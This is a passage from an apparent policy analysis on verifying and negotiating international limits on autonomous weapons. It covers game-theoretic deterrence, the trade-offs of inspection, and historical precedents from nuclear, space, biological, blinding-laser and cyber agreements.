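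A penalty also works only if cheating is detected. If the chance of detection is 0.1 and d = 0.7, the penalty L has to be about 22 for restraint to hold, more than three times what the cheater loses when mutual restraint ends. If the chance is zero, no penalty is large enough. The strategic case against a treaty on human control that has no means of verification is that almost nobody would expect to face the legal penalty it adds.

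Real governments may also fail to punish the breaches they detect. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms-control process. If a government responds to only half the breaches it finds, the required chance of detection doubles, from 0.43 to 0.86 at d = 0.7. A treaty could help by defining in advance what counts as a breach, but governments could also overlook breaches to protect the treaty.

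The game leaves out false alarms, which would sometimes end an agreement that both sides were keeping. It also assumes that what each government wants stays fixed, so it does not cover treaties that would change the payoffs by changing how commanders or voters think about autonomous weapons. Even when restraint can hold, both states will build if each expects the other to.

### Monitoring that reveals too much

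Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that fear of secret cheating cannot by itself explain why states so seldom limit their weapons, because states could in principle open every base and factory to inspectors, which would cost far less than an arms race. In their model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

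Inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may also show how to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman conclude that monitoring must reveal enough to deter the inspected state from cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would do better by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. No agreement is possible when deterring cheating requires more monitoring than the inspected state can safely allow.

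Between the two world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not air or land forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers were enough to check compliance. Civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to making bombers, and telling whether they had would have required inspections. France insisted on inspections, but Britain refused, partly for fear of exposing what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". Its stocks of war material had fallen to a level that was safe only while other countries did not know about it.

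A state that refuses inspection may have a secret unrelated to cheating. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but went on obstructing inspectors. The security office that had hidden those programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The CIA had already penetrated inspection teams. American officials mostly took his resistance as a sign that he had weapons to hide, which contributed to the war in 2003.

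Negotiators can ease this problem, as they did with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised it could not accept them on its own territory. It later proposed access to a single production facility, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the plant was banned without revealing the details of permitted ones. The American and Soviet governments both came to see the remaining risk as small.

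The arms races in these cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the trade-off is important. But Coe and Vaynman chose settings in which governments worried about inspection, and it is hard to say how often other disputes would have prevented an agreement anyway.

### Autonomy in software

Limits on autonomous weapons seem especially hard to verify. Scharre and Lamberth's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) notes that a bomb or missile with an advanced guidance algorithm can look the same as one without it. The same drone may attack under remote control one day and by itself the next. In *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (2025), the drone researcher Zachary Kallenborn writes that autonomy may be just a setting on a weapon that people otherwise control remotely.

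Inspectors would need access to the software to see the setting, and that access might also show them which objects the weapon mistakes for targets and how to deceive it. After they left, the army could install a different version on every weapon it owned, far faster than it could build missiles or enrich uranium, so the inspection would prove little about what the weapons were running a week later.

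Nuclear inspectors have been able to use physical evidence. The 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so experts developed equipment that distinguished the two by their neutron signatures. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) find no equivalent for AI in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. Researchers are learning to interpret what happens inside neural networks, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

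Engineers have proposed ways around this problem. CSET's *AI Verification* suggests limited software inspections to check whether any AI in a system could control the functions an agreement regulates. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers building tamper-resistant devices into the weapons. If a device only reported on compliance, a state could switch off the reporting at any time, so the arrangement would last only if both sides wanted it and each could respond to a shutoff by doing the same. A device that enforced the rule would give a stronger guarantee, but military commanders would have to trust it in a war.

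States could also agree on limits that don't require inspecting software. Scharre and Lamberth suggest limits on physical features such as size, endurance or payload, or on behaviour that rivals can watch, such as how an uncrewed ship acts near other vessels. They also consider controls on AI chips, though these belong more to the frontier AI debate. A ban on all small armed drones would be easier to check than a ban on only those that use AI. But around 40 countries had armed drones by 2024, according to Altmann, who thinks they will not give them up soon.

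Better sensors may not solve the verification problem. In *Proving the Negative*, which is mainly about limits on AI training, Daley (2026) warns that the systems that help a monitor detect cheating can also infer secrets from apparently harmless data. The inspected state then has reason to share less, which leaves more doubt about compliance and prompts the other side to ask for more access.

### Checks after an attack

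Altmann, a physicist, considers it practically impossible to confirm in advance that a drone cannot attack by itself. He proposes checking afterwards whether a person ordered each attack, in five steps:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls and the commands, while the weapon separately records when it fired.
2. Software turns each record into a short code, called a hash. Changing a single bit of the record would change the code, but nobody can reconstruct the record from the code.
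3. The army keeps the records. An international body collects only the codes.
4. Months later, when the information has lost its military value, the body asks for the full records of certain attacks, chosen at random or because of doubts.
5. It computes the codes again. If they match, nobody has altered the records.

This scheme eases the trade-off because an enemy would learn almost nothing during the fighting. Cheating would still be possible, and Altmann says it needs systematic study. An army might, for example, leave some attacks out of the system. The records would also show that someone gave the command but not whether they thought about it, so an operator who pressed the button by reflex would still appear to comply. The scheme suits a rule that a person must control every attack by an uncrewed weapon, with exceptions for close-in defence, but the looser December 2025 draft would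 have let some weapons choose targets within set limits.

Kallenborn looks for evidence on the battlefield instead. Reactions too fast for a person, or hundreds of drones adjusting to events together, would suggest autonomy. Investigators could also examine crashed drones. A drone that cannot receive remote commands probably acted autonomously, and one without a specialised AI chip probably did not. Military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves, so this evidence will often be incomplete. But in the game, a patient government may need only a modest chance of detection, which several imperfect methods together might provide.

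### Why rivals pledge anyway

A government might pledge to do what it would do anyway. In the game, a state that gains no more from cheating secretly than from mutual restraint has no reason to cheat, so its rival does not need inspectors. The 2024 promise by the United States and China to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons may be an example. Neither country could easily check whether the other was complying, but a president has little to gain from letting software start a nuclear war, whatever the other side does.

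Pledges can also help states coordinate. Where mutual restraint and mutual building are both stable outcomes, a public statement may help each side expect restraint from the other and show roughly what is off limits. Pledges may also come with exchanges of information. Fujimoto and Benz recommend the confidence-building measures that governments used during the Cold War, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without setting limits. Such measures benefit two armies that fear an accidental clash, even if neither trusts the other.

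*The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) identifies three aims that states pursue in such agreements, often at once: disarmament, stability and advantage. A government seeking advantage might endorse a principle that it expects to restrain its rival more than itself. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) attribute this strategy to China, saying that it favours international control of military AI because it "intends to cheat". This is a claim about intentions, and China would have little need to cheat under the ban it has proposed, because the ban is so narrow.

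The suspicion still matters. When a pledge is easy to sign, governments that don't intend to keep it can sign as readily as those that do. Rivals therefore learn little about a government's intentions from its signature, and would be unwise to rely on the pledge.

### Rules without inspectors

Humanitarian law provides counterexamples. The 1899 ban on expanding bullets, the 1925 protocol against poison gas and the CCW have no formal verification, and Scharre and Lamberth count all three among the agreements that show arms control can work without it. States can often observe compliance for themselves. But agreements without formal verification can also fail. The Biological Weapons Convention has none, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes its notorious violations.

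These successes mostly fit the game. Armies gave up lasers designed to blind people permanently but kept lasers that dazzle them temporarily, so they had little to gain by cheating. Fear of retaliation explains much of the restraint over gas. Germany used gas in the Second World War, but never against powers that could retaliate with it. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that an agreement's legal status has had little or no bearing on whether it succeeded. Their cases differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of law, but they show that states have broken treaties and kept informal promises.

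Human control may slow an army when speed matters most, and it is hard to verify because a crater looks the same whether a person or a program chose the target. Scharre and Lamberth also find that complete bans usually did better than rules allowing a weapon in some circumstances, such as the early limits on submarines and bombing. Much of the two-tier approach consists of such conditional rules. Complicated limits have worked between two superpowers in peacetime, but that gives little reason to expect them to work in a convention with 128 parties that regulates conduct in war.

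Other evidence fits the strategic explanation less well. Altmann observed in 2024 that verification had been prominent in earlier arms-control debates but not yet in the one about autonomous weapons. An American commission on AI and national security had called arms control for AI-enabled weapons technically unverifiable at present, but delegations opposing a treaty have relied mainly on other arguments. They could be worried about verification without saying so. Altmann also notes that governments have used verification as a pretext when they did not want to oppose arms control openly, so more frequent objections about verification would be weak evidence that the concern is real.

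If states give up little by making pledges that no one can verify, it is also hard to explain why the United States and China declined to endorse the 2026 REAIM document. They may have feared that its nonbinding pledges would later become binding, but that is a different explanation from the difficulty of verifying limits.

The history of inspections also suggests that agreement on verification depends only partly on technology. Uppsala University (2026) counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Relations between the major powers worsened over those years, while satellites and sensors did not. States that expect to fight may refuse even inspections that work.

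### Duties open to partial checks

A treaty on autonomous weapons would also contain duties that are easier to check than human control. A government could show that it has an office for weapons reviews, publish its procedures, and release parts of old reviews without revealing how a weapon works. Foreign officers could attend training or watch a demonstration of the mechanism that deactivates a weapon. These measures would not prove that a review was thorough or that soldiers would use the mechanism in combat, but they would make it hard for a state to hide that it conducts no reviews.

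The gain from breaking such duties is probably small too. If skipping reviews is worth 3.5 instead of 5, a detection chance of about 0.11 would deter a government with d = 0.7. So the strategic explanation is weakest for reviews and training, where occasional checks might be enough to make a binding duty work.

The United States could reply that the checks would be unequal. Coe and Vaynman expect compliance to be easier to observe in open societies. American reporters and legislators would notice if the Pentagon skipped its reviews, while Russia might produce the paperwork and ignore it. This is a reason to ask for stronger reporting rules, but Washington has preferred voluntary openness.

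Governments decide how much checking is enough partly on political grounds. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. As Daley notes, neither number came from a technical expert. Each reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

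Governments can narrow such disputes by testing verification methods before they agree on limits. Scientists spent two decades working on methods that later became part of the verification system for the comprehensive test ban. Altmann suggests first testing his recording scheme in simulations, then having a trusted intermediary hold the codes as a voluntary measure before any treaty exists. A simulation would expose no real weapon, so a government whose main objection is verification would have little reason to refuse to take part.

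## Pledges that became arms-control treaties

Some governments resist even non-binding texts because they fear the texts will become binding, and there is some precedent for this. At least four arms-control pledges led to treaties between 1963 and 1995. Because all four are successes, they can't show how often pledges become law, but they show what each pledge contributed and how far the great powers had already lost interest in the weapon.

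| Pledge | Treaty | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test moratorium, November 1958 | Partial Test Ban Treaty, August 1963 | 4 years 9 months |
| UN resolution on weapons in orbit, October 1963 | Outer Space Treaty, January 1967 | 3 years 3 months |
| American renunciation of biological weapons, November 1969 | Biological Weapons Convention, April 1972 | 2 years 4 months |
| American policy on blinding lasers, September 1995 | CCW protocol on blinding lasers, October 1995 | 6 weeks |

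### The nuclear test moratorium

By early November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a permanent ban in Geneva. Each government had announced its own suspension without signing an agreement. At the end of 1959 President Dwight Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice first.

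Verification was one obstacle to a treaty. The sensors of the time could not reliably tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, and according to a Hoover Institution history, a country might have hidden a small test by setting it off in a large cavern. The American military also wanted to resume testing. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Defense Department thought the moratorium was delaying weapons development and endangering national security, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. President John F. Kennedy, who took office in 1961, had misgivings about ending it. The National Security Archive (2003) notes that some of the pressure to resume testing came from people who wanted to test small tactical weapons, and that Soviet leaders faced pressure to test too.

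On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it exploded a bomb two days later. Dozens more tests followed that autumn, including one of the most powerful bomb ever exploded. A series of that size takes months to prepare, so Moscow had presumably been preparing while still observing the moratorium. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study from the American research organisation CNA, classes the episode as one that "began as a success before ending in failure".

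The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 gave Kennedy and Khrushchev a strong reason to want a test ban, and the public was alarmed about radioactive fallout. In the summer of 1963 the two leaders dropped underground tests from the talks, which removed the dispute over inspections. Negotiators in Moscow finished the treaty in less than two weeks.

The United States and the Soviet Union continued testing underground for nearly thirty years. The National Security Archive notes that France and China ignored the treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere, but it also calls the treaty a significant success for public health.

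The moratorium probably contributed little to this. It gave the negotiators nearly three years in which neither side tested, but the eventual treaty covered only the tests that each side could monitor with its own instruments, and it left both free to keep developing weapons. The pledge's collapse may have helped more than the pledge did, by showing how little an informal promise guaranteed. The Soviet Union had dropped its promise at two days' notice, whereas the treaty requires a party to give three months' notice before it withdraws.

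### Weapons in orbit

The test ban made the next pledge, on space, easier to reach. The Soviet Union had earlier tied any agreement on space to the closure of American bases abroad, and the United States had wanted inspections. In 1963 Raymond Garthoff, a State Department official, told a Soviet counterpart that Washington would not insist on inspections. Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko soon publicly proposed a joint declaration, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025). The United States could make this concession because it expected to track launches and orbiting objects on its own.

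Kennedy and Gromyko met on 10 October, and a week later the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution by acclamation, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. The resolution, *Question of general and complete disarmament* (1963), welcomes the U.S. and Soviet governments' "expressions" of an intention not to station nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in space, and calls on all states to refrain from putting them in orbit. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes the resolution as committing the two governments, which is stronger than its actual wording.

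In December the UN General Assembly also adopted, without a vote, the *Declaration of Legal Principles Governing the Activities of States* (1963). It contains wider rules, including one that no country may claim the Moon or any other celestial body.

Some resistance came from the American Joint Chiefs, who had sought a loophole in the 1963 statement, according to the online journal The Space Review. A resolution spared Kennedy another treaty vote in the Senate, which had approved the test ban only about three weeks earlier.

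By 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union were both preparing to send people to the Moon, and neither wanted the other to claim or fortify it. Each submitted a draft treaty that June. The American draft dealt only with celestial bodies, but the United States accepted the wider Soviet version, which covered all of outer space. The Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements* reproduces the treaty's preamble, which recalls the General Assembly's October 1963 resolution. Article IV repeats the resolution's language on placing weapons of mass destruction in orbit almost word for word, except that states now "undertake not to" do what the Assembly had asked them to refrain from doing.

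The treaty does not ban conventional weapons in orbit, attacks on satellites or nuclear missiles that pass through space on the way to a target, and it does not provide for inspecting satellites. Its limits came into question within a year. When the *New York Times* reported in June 1967 that the Pentagon was planning a nuclear-armed defence system in orbit, the State Department concluded internally that such a system would break the treaty because it would station the weapons in orbit permanently. Later that year the United States disclosed that the Soviet Union was developing a missile that would enter orbit and come down before completing one orbit, but decided that this was not a breach.

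The two countries probably held back mainly because bombs in orbit had little military value. They were harder to control and aim than missiles in silos, and neither country needed them to threaten the other. The pledge helped in a smaller way by separating the issue of weapons in orbit from the disputes over bases and inspections, and by giving the negotiators of 1966 an agreed paragraph to start from.

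The calculation may have changed for Russia since then. In 2024 American officials said it was developing a satellite to carry a nuclear device, which Russia denied. That December the General Assembly reaffirmed the ban by 167 votes to 4, over Russian objections (Kuramitsu 2024, *UN Reaffirms Outer Space Treaty*). If Russia put such a device in orbit, other governments could accuse it of breaking a treaty rather than going back on a stated intention.

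### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would renounce all methods of biological warfare, even in retaliation. He limited biological research to defence and ordered officials to plan the disposal of existing stocks. In the same statement he backed the aims of a draft treaty that Britain had recently proposed. In February 1970 he extended the pledge to toxins, the poisons that living things produce.

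Nixon's decision followed a review of whether the weapons were worth keeping. Their effects were slow and depended on the weather, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Biological weapons were also cheap, so showing how well they worked might have encouraged weaker states to develop their own. The Joint Chiefs of Staff still argued for keeping an offensive option.

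Abroad, the main resistance came from the Soviet Union and its allies, which wanted one treaty on both chemical and biological weapons. They argued that a treaty on biological weapons alone would weaken the case against chemical ones. The Soviet Union dropped this condition in March 1971, and in August it and the United States submitted identical drafts. The convention opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in 1975.

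To reach agreement, governments left inspections out of the Biological Weapons Convention. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action against itself. Governments also left chemical weapons for a later treaty, which they did not complete until 1993.

The Soviet Union helped to write the convention and then broke it on a large scale. In the early 1970s it expanded its biological weapons programme, using a civilian organisation called Biopreparat as cover for much of the work. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. More became known about the programme after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992. The parties to the convention later spent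 six years negotiating a verification system, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

Nixon's pledge did more to bring about a treaty than the moratorium or the orbital resolution did. The United States disarmed unilaterally, and its support gave the British draft a much better chance. But the treaty mostly confirmed a decision the United States had already made on military grounds, and the Soviet government had made no such decision. Some former officials have said that Moscow assumed the American programme was continuing in secret, and without inspections it would have been hard to prove that the programme had ended.

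### Blinding lasers before 1995

The closest precedent for a treaty on autonomous weapons is the CCW's own ban on lasers designed to blind people. Its parties agreed to the ban by consensus in October 1995, before any army had used such lasers widely.

Sweden first proposed a ban on blinding laser weapons in 1973 and tried again with Switzerland at a Red Cross conference in 1986 (Doswald-Beck, 1996). Doswald-Beck, an ICRC lawyer who took part in the later negotiations, writes in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* that most governments thought the subject was science fiction and that the few interested in such weapons opposed the proposal. In 1988 a US Army legal memorandum, reproduced by the ICRC, concluded that using lasers against people was lawful because they would cause no unnecessary suffering compared with other battlefield wounds.

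The ICRC then brought together lawyers, doctors, soldiers and laser specialists for four meetings between 1989 and 1991. Opponents of regulation argued that it was better to be blinded than killed. The participants disagreed about whether existing law prohibited deliberate blinding, but a large majority thought a specific rule was advisable and suggested a new CCW protocol.

Even then, the parties called their 1995 review conference to deal with landmines. Lasers were on the agenda only because Sweden insisted. In January 1995, at the last preparatory meeting, 25 countries supported a protocol. France and Britain worried that soldiers who accidentally blinded someone with a rangefinder might face accusations. Only the United States opposed having any protocol. *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995) quotes the US delegate, Michael Matheson, as saying that the difficulties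 for lawful lasers would "outweigh any arguable humanitarian benefits".

### The American reversal

On 1 September 1995, three weeks before the conference opened in Vienna, Defense Secretary William Perry announced that the United States prohibited the use of lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and supported negotiations on a ban.

Several kinds of pressure had built up that year. In the spring a Chinese company, Norinco, advertised a portable laser that could injure an enemy's eyes, which suggested that such weapons would soon spread. In May Human Rights Watch (1995) published details of American programmes and reported that senior officials had stopped the Marines, for "humane reasons", from using an experimental laser in Somalia. Fifty-one members of Congress wrote to Perry in July. After an intense debate inside the Pentagon, the official Jan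 Lodal told Arkin that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for blinding.

The armed forces would have lost little from an American ban. In September 1995, Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* cited estimates that the United States had spent more than $400 million on laser weapons without fully fielding one. These weapons would have added very little against tanks and long-range guided weapons.

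But low military value does not explain the timing, because the Army was still buying laser weapons. On 31 August, the day before Perry's announcement, it signed a contract for fifty Laser Countermeasure Systems, rifle-mounted devices that could burn a person's retina from 3,000 feet. The Army described them as weapons against optical equipment, and Human Rights Watch suspected that Perry's wording was meant to protect them. A laser aimed at someone looking through binoculars would blind that person, but their vision would not count as "unenhanced".

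The suspicion was wrong, or at least out of date within weeks. On 5 October, as delegates in Vienna were settling the text, the Pentagon ordered the Army to end the programme. The Pentagon's spokesman said that Perry wanted the United States to lead by "swearing off the development and use of lasers intentionally designed to blind people". The pledge had led the government to give up a weapon that its wording arguably allowed. The negotiations may have been decisive, since buying the weapon while asking others to ban something similar would have been awkward.

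### What the laser protocol bans

The conference set aside only four half-day sessions for lasers. On the evening of 3 October, a few delegations worked out the most disputed wording among themselves and presented it to the others as the only possible version.

Most of the ban's limits came from Perry's policy, which the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *An Amendment and Three Protocols to the 1980 Conventional Weapons Convention* (2008) described as the foundation of the text. Other delegations did clarify the wording. France took "specifically designed" to mean designed only to blind, while the United States said it also covered weapons with other functions. The ICRC pressed to include the American interpretation in the protocol itself, so Article 1 now bans lasers designed to blind "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions".

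Article 2 was harder to agree on. An earlier draft would have forbidden soldiers to use any laser to blind people, and Britain and the United States feared that this would lead to war crimes charges over accidents. Germany's delegation answered that the real concern was the people who might be blinded. The final article puts the duty on governments, which must take "all feasible precautions" to avoid causing permanent blindness when they use other lasers. Under Article 3, the protocol does not prohibit blinding as an incidental effect of lawful laser use.

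Ten states wanted to ban production as well, but four objected that this would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate. Austria proposed an article requiring parties to consult one another about compliance, but the proposal failed, mainly for lack of time. Austria had more success with a ban on transfers, though it remained in doubt until the last days.

The exemption for lasers used against optical equipment is still open to dispute. Arkin concluded that the letter of the protocol bans only lasers used against the naked eye. Doswald-Beck replied, in effect, that blinding someone through binoculars could not be "incidental", because the laser would do nothing to the binoculars. The protocol also permits dazzlers, which are meant to blind only temporarily. Human Rights Watch (1998) asked how the Pentagon would prevent anyone from using them to cause permanent injury. American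 forces later used dazzlers to warn drivers at checkpoints in Iraq.

The protocol came six weeks after Perry's pledge, but Sweden had first asked for a ban 22 years earlier. The protocol entered into force in 1998, and a United Nations treaty record shows that the United States did not consent to be bound until January 2009. The Pentagon followed the policy throughout those years without a treaty obligation to do so.

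Perry's announcement was still probably decisive for the other parties, because the conference worked by consensus and American opposition alone could have stopped the protocol. The shift in American interests explains why the government could make the pledge while giving up little. Campaigners and members of Congress help explain why it made the pledge before the conference rather than after. The pledge removed the threat of an American veto and supplied the text, but it also kept the ban narrow.

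### Whether lasers are a precedent for autonomous weapons

In 2015 campaigners presented the ban on blinding lasers as a model. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* pointed out that governments had agreed to a protocol even though they disagreed about whether blinding was already illegal. India and Sweden thought existing law prohibited it but still wanted a specific rule. Governments had also worried about losing useful lasers, but armies continued to use lasers to guide weapons, and surgeons now use them to correct eyesight.

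The same paper conceded that blinding lasers would not have transformed warfare and that autonomous weapons might, but concluded that this made a ban more urgent. Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, objected that it also makes governments much less willing to agree to one. With lasers, they knew exactly what they were giving up and could often achieve the same purpose with a dazzler. An autonomous weapon can react faster than any person and operate where a person could not survive.

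Crootof combined two historical studies into a list of twelve conditions that favour a successful ban, including that the weapon is ineffective, that armed forces have not yet adopted it and that others can detect violations. Only one, an active civil society campaign, clearly helped the case for banning autonomous weapons. The rest were irrelevant, inconclusive or unfavourable. One of these, a clear scope, has looked less unfavourable since the expert group agreed on its characterisation in September 2026.

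A blinding laser is also a specific device that causes a specific injury, whereas autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon. The ICRC could illustrate its campaign against blinding lasers with photographs of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. Autonomy causes no distinctive injury, and the most familiar images of it come from films.

The legal argument also changes. Campaigners could say that blinding lasers caused unnecessary suffering, which the law of war had long prohibited. An autonomous weapon may kill with an ordinary, lawful bullet, so campaigners have to object to the lack of human control, where the law is less settled.

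One response is to require human control over all weapons instead of looking for a class of weapons to ban. In *Stepping back from the brink*, Sauer considers a binding duty of this kind difficult but feasible to achieve in the CCW. Sauer belongs to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which helped to found the campaign for a treaty, so not everyone who doubts the comparison opposes new law.

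The laser protocol's structure may be easier to copy than the politics behind it. The protocol bans a narrow class of laser weapons, requires precautions with other lasers and protects lawful uses. The CCW's recent drafts take a similar two-tier approach.

In 1995 the United States brought its new policy to Vienna and asked other states to adopt the wording, but in September 2026 it reportedly helped remove provisions that resembled its own directive on autonomous weapons. A revised directive with a clear prohibition could reverse that position if Washington were willing to let other states turn it into law. However, Perry's change of mind was enough in 1995 partly because Russia had approved of a ban the year before, whereas Russia now objects too.

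## Pledges that stayed voluntary

Russia sees no need for new law on autonomous weapons, but it has spent years asking for a treaty on how states behave in cyberspace. The United States and many of its allies say existing law is enough for cyberspace. Both sides accept the same eleven cyberspace norms, which have stayed voluntary for more than a decade. Pledges on short-range nuclear weapons, ballistic missiles and anti-satellite tests have also stayed voluntary, though states removed thousands of weapons from service under the nuclear one.

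### The eleven cyber norms

In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 governments, including those of China, Russia and the United States, agreed on eleven norms for peacetime. Among other things, the norms ask states:

- not to damage critical infrastructure, such as power grids, through cyber operations that violate international law
- not to knowingly let anyone use their territory for wrongful cyber operations
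- not to harm the teams that respond to computer emergencies in other countries
- to help a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack, if it asks
- to encourage people to report software vulnerabilities responsibly.

In December 2015 the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the experts' report. The same month, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack, and Russia denied involvement. The attack seems a very clear case for the norm on critical infrastructure, but that norm covers only operations that break international law, and governments disagree about when a cyber operation does that.

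That disagreement stopped the next group of experts from producing a report in 2017. The General Assembly then set up two rival groups, one proposed by Russia and one by the United States. Both reaffirmed the norms in 2021, and a single working group open to all UN members continued the work until July 2025.

The voluntary process did produce some practical results. In May 2024 the UN launched a directory that officials can use to reach their counterparts in other countries during an incident, according to Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025). Over 100 states have also published a position on how international law applies in cyberspace, individually or as part of a group, according to *EU Statement* (2026) from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. Khotcholava's *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (2026) counts only 37 with a position of their own.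 Most of the difference comes from joint texts by the European Union and the African Union. These statements could eventually help form customary law, but a government that signs a regional text may not have worked out what it would say about a particular attack.

### The 2025 compromise

The working group adopted its final report by consensus in July 2025. Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* describes a central dispute over whether to implement the existing norms or write new ones. Western governments wanted to implement the existing norms, while Russia insisted on language about legally binding measures.

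Governments reached consensus largely by removing text, as they had with the September 2026 report on autonomous weapons. At the request of Russia, Cuba, Iran and others, they deleted a sentence saying that a cyber operation may count as a use of force if its scale and effects match those of a conventional one. The final report also omits humanitarian law and human rights law, which dozens of states had wanted it to mention. The group had planned to adopt a voluntary checklist of steps for carrying out the norms, but left it for further discussion. The report still allows states to discuss additional binding obligations "if appropriate".

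The United States refused to accept a separate group on international law because some states had said they would use it to promote new binding obligations. It opposed even discussing such obligations, for fear that talks might lead to them. Opponents of a treaty on autonomous weapons seem to have had the same fear when they cut a non-binding report.

The 2025 report also created a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism. Even its full name is a compromise between Russian and French proposals, a "wonderfully awkward amalgamation" according to ORF America's *Rare UN Consensus and Progress on Cybersecurity*. The forum meets in plenary every year, holds a review conference every five years, and decides by consensus. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* argues that governments have moved their dispute over new law into a permanent venue without resolving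 it. Earlier mandates expired, which at least pushed governments to agree on a text before the deadline.

In March 2026 the forum's organisational session ended without an agreed agenda, according to Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*. Governments settled the agendas for 2026 and 2027 at the first plenary in July. By then they had blocked 50 of the 92 non-governmental organisations that applied to take part, as EU Cyber Direct reports. A single state can exclude an applicant without giving a reason. UNODA lists the first meetings of the forum's two thematic groups for 7 to 11 December 2026. One will deal with threats to critical infrastructure, and the other with helping countries build the skills to protect it.

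### Who wants a cyber treaty

At the July plenary, Russia's delegate said the voluntary norms were "clearly insufficient" and that states should make them legally binding. The United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026) records that he cited the UN Convention against Cybercrime as proof of demand for new law. Russia had initiated that convention, and 78 countries had signed it. But it covers crime and police cooperation, and governments may find it much easier to agree on those than on limits to their own operations.

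China called Russia's draft concept for a further convention a very good basis for discussion. Iran said states could not put off the question of binding obligations indefinitely. Algeria also wanted a treaty, although, unlike Russia, it holds that humanitarian law applies fully in cyberspace. Its delegate argued that if states could agree on eleven non-binding norms, they should be able to agree on binding rules.

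The American delegate rejected any attempt to use the discussion of international law as a "stalking horse for treaty-making", according to the United Nations transcript. She said existing law remained fit for purpose and that states should spend their time carrying out the eleven norms. South Korea, Israel and Ukraine also opposed a new treaty. France's delegate considered the subject secondary and regretted that the keenest supporters of a treaty were trampling on existing law.

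Each side's position makes sense given what it would gain. Russia denies that existing law applies to cyberspace automatically and in full. If that is right, states have fewer obligations until they agree on a treaty, which Russia would help to write. Western governments want existing law to apply now, and agreeing that a treaty is necessary could suggest that existing law does not apply. Russia also wants a rule requiring states to provide evidence when they blame another state for a cyberattack, which would help Russia because it often faces such accusations. But while it is asking for legal obligations, it is not asking for much outside scrutiny, and it rejects any arrangement under which states would report to each other on how they follow the norms.

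Several governments' positions on autonomous weapons are nearly the opposite of their positions on cyber rules. In Geneva, Russia says that existing law applies fully to autonomous weapons. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand are among the seven states that wanted a draft protocol on these weapons within a year. In New York, Ireland's delegate called new binding cyber rules premature, and New Zealand's did not want any until all states could engage with existing law. Austria's delegate prioritized discussing how existing law applies, and called non-binding norms a "helpful tool".

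States' resistance to binding law therefore seems to depend more on the rules under discussion than on a fixed attitude to treaties. The United States is a less informative case, because it prefers existing law in both forums. Singapore is also consistent, and wants states to study further how existing law applies to cyberspace before they look for gaps in it.

Some small states had a more practical objection. Kiribati's delegation had three people, who between them covered cybersecurity policy, incident response and legal work. Its delegate said that three years of negotiating the cybercrime convention had taken nearly everything they had to give, and that afterwards the country's networks were "not one day better defended". Kiribati does not oppose a treaty in principle, but wants to build its legal capacity first. Supporters of new law seldom consider this burden, which falls mostly on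 countries with little influence over the result.

### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove all tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines. Tactical weapons are meant for use on or near a battlefield. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar Soviet measures eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended them for Russia in January 1992.

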